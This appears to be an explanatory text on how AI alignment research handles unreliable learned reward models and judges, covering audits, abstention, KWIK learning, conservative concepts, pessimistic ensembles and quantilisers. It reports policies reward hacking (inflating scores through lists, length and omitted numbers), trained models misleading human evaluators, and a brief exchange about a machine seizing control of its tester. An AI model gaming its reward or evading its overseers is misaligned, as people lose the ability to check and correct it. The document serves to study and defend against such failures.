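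An accurate detector may also raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs are flipped, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of the flipped pairs and 95% of the normal ones. It catches 95 flipped pairs but also flags 495 normal ones, so only 16% of its warnings are correct.

### A judge that stayed calibrated during training

A proxy with reliable probabilities would need less checking, but those probabilities have to stay reliable as a policy in training keeps changing the inputs. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration throughout a training run, using a judge that their company, FuturixAI, had built. The judge is a 26-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer that gives probabilities for a fixed set of options. For each solution to a mathematics problem, it estimated the probability that the final answer was correct, without access to the answer key.

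The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, to cancel any preference for the first or second option. They then adjusted the probability p with two fitted numbers:

adjusted log-odds = 1.036 × ln(p / (1 − p)) − 0.556

This lowers a probability of 80% to about 71%. They fitted the two numbers on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and kept both numbers fixed during training.

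The policy was a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. It trained for 100 steps, writing eight answers to each of 32 problems per step, with the judge's adjusted probability as the reward. The researchers also checked all 25,600 answers against the key, but didn't use the results for training. The judge's expected calibration error was 0.074. They trained another copy of the policy with rewards based on the probabilities that the judge's underlying language model gave to the option letters. This second judge's calibration error was 0.141, even though they had adjusted it on the same 1,024 answers.

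The first judge's reward, averaged over successive stretches of training, stayed four to six percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. If the policy had been learning to exploit the judge, the reward should have risen relative to that accuracy. The policy's accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems also rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. A policy trained on the answer key reached 76.9%, and one trained on random rewards reached 72.8%. The policy trained with the ordinary language-model judge reached 75.5%. The difference between the two judges' policies was within the margin of error, so better calibration didn't clearly produce a better policy.

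The judge did worse in a run limited to 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed. It gave the answers an average probability of 28%, but only 17% were correct. Part of this gap looks like label shift, as in the flu example. About 36% of the answers used for the adjustment were correct. If the only change was the fall from 36% to 17%, an answer that previously had a 50% chance of being correct would now have about a 27% chance. The judge also became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so label shift is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

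These results come from one run per reward, on mathematics, with a judge about 15 times the size of the policy. A hundred steps is also a short test for overoptimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold reward rose at first too, and Agnihotri and Kapoor don't report how far their policy had moved in KL divergence. Without an answer key for every problem, they couldn't have shown that the judge stayed calibrated, and most tasks that need a learned proxy have no answer key.

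### Audits with fresh human labels

Without a key, builders can audit the proxy by drawing a random sample of the inputs it has judged and asking people for fresh labels. Suppose they check 300 cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or just under 5%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. More generally, n random cases without an error give an upper limit of about 3/n. To show that errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 cases without an error, since 0.9999³⁰,⁰⁰⁰ is also just under 5%. At five minutes per case, the time that Gleave and Irving assume for one comparison, 300 cases take 25 hours and 30,000 take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A single error among 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

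Builders can estimate a proxy's overall error rate by checking a sample of the cases that a detector has flagged and a sample of those it hasn't. Checking only the flagged cases would save time, but in the example at the start of this section, it would find the 100 errors among the 500 unfamiliar answers and miss the 475 among the other 9,500. If people find errors in 20% of the flagged sample and 5% of the unflagged one, weighting each rate by its group's share of the answers gives 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 5% = 5.75%, which is the correct overall rate.

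An audit's limit on the error rate applies only to the mix of inputs that was sampled. If one input in 1,000 is of a kind the proxy always gets wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none. That matters little while the mix stays the same, because such inputs add only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. But the old limit no longer applies if the mix changes, as when a chatbot gains teenage users.

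Optimisation can change the mix of responses much faster. Suppose a reward model enormously overrates one response in 1,000. An audit of 300 random responses will probably find nothing wrong, but when a system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is overrated. Auditors of such a system should sample the responses it selects, and auditors of a policy in training need to repeat the audit as the policy changes.

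Auditors also count only the errors they notice. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators approved 65% of the wrong answers after the model was trained, so they caught about 35%. If auditors with that record checked 300 cases and found no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate would be about 1% / 0.35, or 2.9%, instead of 1%. To make this correction, builders need to know how often the auditors miss errors. They can estimate this by adding answers with known faults to the sample, though planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

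If the auditors share the mistaken belief behind the original labels, they will miss every error it causes, however many cases they check. More time or expertise may not help either if they lack the necessary evidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that only 74% of the computer programs their judge rated more than 90% likely to be correct actually were. They suggest that a judge that reads a program without running it can't see the unusual input on which the program fails. A person who audits programs by reading them has the same limitation, and has to run them to find those failures.

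## What a system can do when its proxy is unsure

A warning that a proxy may be wrong helps only if the system does something other than follow the proxy. It can pass the case to a person, keep to cases similar to ones that people have already approved, lower scores that may be unreliable, or wait for new labels.

### Abstention and Chow's rule

Abstention means declining to give a verdict and passing the case to a person or a safe default. When a classifier does this for some inputs, researchers call it selective prediction. They judge the classifier by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases.

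The engineer C. K. Chow worked out when abstaining is worthwhile. Suppose a wrong verdict on a health answer costs £20, while asking a doctor costs £2 and always produces the right verdict. If the proxy is right with probability p, its own verdict costs £20 × (1 − p) on average. That is more than £2 whenever p is below 90%, so the proxy should abstain below 90%. In general, Chow's rule is

abstain if 1 − p > cost of asking / cost of an error

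No other rule has a lower expected cost as long as the probabilities are right, but they are wrong for the overconfident proxy in the calibration table near the start. Of its 1,000 verdicts, 400 have a confidence above 90%, with an average of 95%. From those figures, the builders would expect 20 errors costing £400, plus £1,200 for sending the other 600 cases to the doctor, a total of £1,600. In fact 60 of the 400 verdicts are wrong, so the total is £2,400, compared with £2,000 for sending every case to the doctor.

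Some errors can cost more than others. Suppose approving a dangerous answer costs £100, rejecting a good one costs £5, and having a person check an answer costs £2. The system should then approve an answer if it is at least 98% likely to be good, reject it if it is less than 40% likely to be good, and otherwise refer it to a person.

The doctor may also be wrong. If she misjudges a tenth of the cases she receives, asking her costs £2 + 0.1 × £20 = £4 on average, and the proxy should abstain only when its confidence is below 80%. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, so passing those cases to them would have been less accurate than tossing a coin.

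### Learners that know what they know

Chow's rule relies on probabilities, which can be badly wrong for unfamiliar inputs. In "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, the learner instead keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far and returns a label only when they all predict the same one. Otherwise, a person labels the input.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) illustrates this with a version of the tank story in which all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. The table extends that example to four hypotheses about which pictures should get a "yes".

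| Picture | Soviet | Sunny | Soviet and sunny | Soviet or sunny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank in sun (labelled yes) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| American tank under cloud (labelled no) | no | no | no | no |
| American tank in sun | no | yes | no | yes |
| Soviet tank under cloud | yes | no | no | yes |

Suppose the learner starts with only two candidate rules, "Soviet" and "sunny". The rules give different labels to an American tank in the sun, so the learner asks for the correct one. The answer "no" eliminates "sunny", and the learner then classifies a Soviet tank under cloud correctly without asking.

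Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with n hypotheses asks at most n − 1 questions. If one hypothesis is right and the person labels correctly, the learner never gives a wrong answer. This holds for any pictures in any order, including under distribution shift. Someone who chose the pictures to cause trouble could only make the learner ask its questions sooner.

With all four hypotheses, the learner has to ask about both of the unlabelled kinds of picture, so it generalises to neither. The same happens whenever the hypotheses include every possible concept, as in the earlier smile example. Smaller sets can be nearly as bad. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* describes one in which each wrong concept differs from the right one on a single input. With a million such concepts, the learner would have to ask about each of a million inputs as it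 came up, which would take about 83,000 hours at five minutes a question.

Using a small set of hypotheses lets the learner ask fewer questions, but the correct hypothesis may not be among them. If it isn't, the others can all agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the army wants to find real Soviet tanks and not plywood decoys. All four hypotheses give a "yes" for a decoy in the sun, so the learner misclassifies it without asking.

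Taylor and colleagues note that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as a short list or weighted sums of a few features. A variant by Szita and Szepesvári (2011) works in some cases where the set lacks the right hypothesis, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features. If that number doubled with each feature, 30 features would require over a billion labels.

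Conformal prediction, a less demanding alternative, outputs a set of plausible labels that contains the correct one about 95% of the time. A system can ask for help whenever the set has more than one label. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble old ones in a technical sense, and it still allows errors in one case in 20, which Taylor and colleagues consider far too many where a single error could be disastrous.

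### Conservative concepts

A system that has to make something, not just classify it, can stay close to examples people have approved. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with a machine that has to make a burrito safe to eat. People show it five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates them may not exclude poison, since none of the ten examples was poisoned. If people add a burrito containing botulinum toxin, labelled "no", the machine may still use ricin, and if they then add one containing ricin, it may use radioactive iodine.

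Arbital suggests looking for a rule that is fairly simple but accepts as few things as possible. In its example, all five approved burritos happened to contain no poison, so a narrow rule would exclude poisons that nobody had thought to mention. The rule still has to allow a sixth burrito, so it can't list the exact arrangements of molecules in the first five.

A system can draw a narrow boundary by recording the range of each measurement among the approved examples. If the five burritos weigh between 300 and 400 grams and contain no ricin, the rule accepts only burritos within those ranges. If the truly safe burritos are also exactly those within some range on every measurement, the recorded ranges must lie inside the true ones. Everything the machine makes is then safe, but it will never make a perfectly good burrito of 450 grams.

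That guarantee depends on the measurements. If nobody measures iodine, the rule can't exclude it. The guarantee also fails when safety depends on combinations of ingredients. If two approved burritos contain different preservatives, the rule accepts a burrito with both, even if the preservatives are poisonous together.

In the discussion below the entry, one commenter asks whether this is just a simple classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. Another writes down a loss function for it, which is roughly

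100 × false-positive rate + false-negative rate + penalty for complexity

One reply is that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, and the difficulty is doing so when the examples are ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. The burrito example supports this. The simplest rule already gets all ten examples right, so it has no false positives on them, and multiplying the penalty by 100 doesn't narrow the boundary. To narrow it, the penalty would have to apply to unlabelled things that the rule accepts.

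The comparison with KWIK learning is closer. Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept as whatever is unambiguously positive. In the burrito example, the narrowest set of ranges that fits the labels accepts exactly the things that every fitting set accepts. A conservative concept therefore treats "unsure" as "no" instead of asking, as a KWIK learner would.

Christiano (2016) doubts that anyone needs to work on conservative concepts separately. In his example, the builders have a burrito tester that is reliable given enough time, and they reward the machine according to the tester's verdicts. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, a capable machine will learn it and stay within it, because that earns the reward. The tester would only have to check about 1% of burritos, so each check could use 50 times the resources that went into making one. Yudkowsky asks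 in reply whether the machine might seize control of the tester, or use a poison that its builders didn't know about. Christiano agrees that finding a strategy that lets the tester win against the machine is the biggest open problem in his approach.

Arbital also acknowledges that a powerful enough search might find a dangerous burrito even within a narrow boundary. It suggests having the machine favour familiar methods as well as familiar results, for example by buying ingredients and cooking them instead of building the burrito with nanomachines. The machine could report any unusual step and wait for approval.

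### Scoring by a low estimate

The builders of a reward model can't easily leave a response unscored in the middle of training, but they can lower the scores they trust least, an approach called pessimism. Most commonly, they train several reward models and combine the scores in a way that penalises disagreement.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
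| A | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |
| B | 2.0, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 8.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.90 |

One reward model greatly overrates response B, which gives B a higher mean score than response A. Worst-case optimisation, which uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, both favour A. The lowest score overrates a response only if every model does.

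The scores must also be on a common scale, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure. If one of the five scored everything ten points lower, it would always give the lowest score, and the other four would make no difference. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the scores for each pair close to zero.

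In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested pessimism in an experiment like Gao and colleagues'. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensemble raised the final gold reward compared with a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones (70% in the abstract). Neither pessimistic method showed any overoptimisation, whereas the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, pessimism alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

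Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Like Gleave and Irving, they suspected that a shared pretrained model makes an ensemble's members too alike, so they pretrained five language models from scratch and made ensembles from those as well. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected summaries of Reddit posts beat those of the starting policy. Single reward models averaged 85.3%, ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and ensembles with separate pretraining reached 90%. How they combined the scores mattered less. Taking the mean usually worked about as well as any other method, and taking the lowest score worked worse than the alternatives overall.

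Reinforcement learning also changed how the policies wrote. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the helpfulness data, but about half of the trained policy's responses. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original posts. Summaries from policies trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the risk of getting one wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

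The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Coste and colleagues measured success with another learned reward model, which might well have given lists higher scores too. The errors in their labels were also random, whereas people tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging can help. If each of J reward models has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, then

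variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.6, five models reduce the variance to 0.68σ², and 100 models reduce it only to about 0.60σ². Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every model overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists were one point better. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

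### Later forms of pessimism

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining scores are versions of one formula:

pessimistic score = −β × ln(average of exp(−score / β))

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty. The formula gives the mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. In between, it gives roughly the mean minus variance/(2β). With β = 1, response A in the earlier table scores 2.99 and response B scores 2.52.

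*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case method to DPO's implicit rewards. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes one reward model to give low estimates, and reports that policies trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one.

Pessimism can also work without an ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict a reward model's internal activity on ordinary responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. The paper trains the network only on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then uses it in best-of-N sampling on three tests. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N, and then the accuracy at N = 512.

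| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. In one case, it moved a wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary response worked best, which reflects how bad the reward model was there more than the value of the penalty. These tests also suit the method because a correct answer usually follows a familiar format, whereas a brilliant but unusual essay would lose points.

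A system can also limit how far the selected responses drift as a group. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a sampling method that, unlike best-of-N, doesn't get worse as N grows. Yu and colleagues consider the method too cautious because it often fails to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a reasoning model closer to its starting policy during offline training can worsen reward hacking when the model later trains on its own responses. Developers often assume that this caution makes the later training safer.

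### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is pessimistic about whole models of the world. At each step, the agent either acts or lets a human mentor act. It assigns probabilities to many world-models and keeps the most probable ones, adding them until their total probability reaches a chosen level. It then picks the plan whose worst case across those models is best.

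Suppose the three most likely world-models have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the level is 90%, so the agent considers the first two. A novel plan would earn 10 points in the first and none in the second, while a familiar plan would earn 6 and 5. The agent chooses the familiar plan because its worst case is 5 rather than 0. If the level were 60%, the agent would consider only the first model and choose the novel plan. The agent also estimates what the mentor would earn, and defers to the mentor if that estimate exceeds its own plan's worst case by more than a random margin.

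If the agent's models include the true world, it eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. Its designers can also make it very unlikely that the agent will ever directly cause a given kind of event before the mentor has. They don't need to define the event, but they need a limit on how complex its definition would be, and more complex events require a more pessimistic agent.

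Nobody could run this agent, because it reasons about infinitely many world-models. Cohen also admits that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never do much better than its mentor. In a summary below the post, the researcher Rohin Shah warns that the agent might end up always deferring to the mentor.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser (2015) limits how hard a system searches. It starts from a base distribution of actions that are safe on average, such as what people ordinarily do. It ranks those actions by how well they are expected to work and picks one at random from the top fraction q, for example the top 1%.

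This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If the base distribution has an expected cost of C, and no action has a negative cost, then

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ C / q

Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 causes a disaster that costs £1 million, so C is £100. With q = 1%, the expected cost is at most £10,000, and the chance of disaster is at most 1%. The chance reaches 1% only if all the disastrous plans are in the top 1%. A system that always chose the top plan might cause the disaster every time.

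The bound is stricter than a KL limit. In the earlier chatbot example, dangerous drug advice rose from one answer in 100,000 to one in 100, with a KL divergence of only 0.06 nats. A quantiliser with q = 1% could raise it to at most one in 1,000. Best-of-100 sampling has the same limit, since it makes no response more than 100 times as likely.

Taylor and colleagues say the main difficulty is finding a base distribution whose actions are safe on average and whose top 1% are good enough to do the job. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantiliser with q = 1% would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a cure. Reducing q to one in a million could make the cure certain, but the cost bound would rise to a million times C. The bound also applies to each choice separately, so a system that makes 1,000 choices can incur 1,000 times the cost.

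### Fresh labels from the current policy

Builders can correct a reward model's errors as they appear instead of working around them. They train the policy for a while, ask people to compare some of its latest responses, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and repeat. DAgger uses a similar loop for imitation learning.

In the earlier example of extremal Goodhart, the proxy learned from short answers that longer was always better. Suppose the builders stop when the policy reaches 500 words and collect comparisons around that length. An answer of 450 words is worth 7.9 and one of 550 words is worth 6.9, so people prefer the shorter one. The retrained proxy then pushes the policy back towards 400 words, the best length. If the builders had waited until 800 words, the policy would have spent part of its training writing answers worth nothing.

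Eisenstein and colleagues' original labels included too few lists to show when a policy used too many, but people comparing the trained policy's responses would have seen lists in half of them. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles would still help much if training included regular new labels.

Fresh labels have no general guarantee like those of Chow's rule or the quantiliser. They correct the reward model's errors on new kinds of response if people notice those errors and the model can learn from the labels. They don't correct mistakes that people keep making, such as approving convincing but wrong answers.

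They also take a lot of people's time. Ten rounds of 5,000 comparisons, at five minutes per comparison, take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of one person's full-time work, and training may have to stop while people finish them.

### What each response requires of people

| Response | What people provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Correct verdicts on the cases passed to them | Whenever the system is in use |
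| Conservative concepts | Varied, approved examples, and measurements of everything that matters | Before use, plus checks on unusual steps |
| Pessimism | One set of labels, or a safe base distribution for a quantiliser | Mostly before training |
| Fresh labels | Verdicts on the policy's latest responses | Repeatedly during training |

The cost of abstention grows with use. If a chatbot answers a million questions a day and abstains on 1% of them, at five minutes each, more than 100 people must work full-time to deal with the rest. Fresh labels cost the same however many people later use the chatbot. An ensemble needs more computing but no more human work, which probably explains much of its appeal to researchers. (Cohen's agent is an exception, because it needs a mentor on call.)

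Abstention and fresh labels also require people to judge the hardest cases correctly, including responses that a policy may have learned to make persuasive. Conservative concepts and quantilisers require people to recognise or record ordinary behaviour that is safe, which is easier, but a system that uses these methods gives up most of the good actions that nobody has tried.
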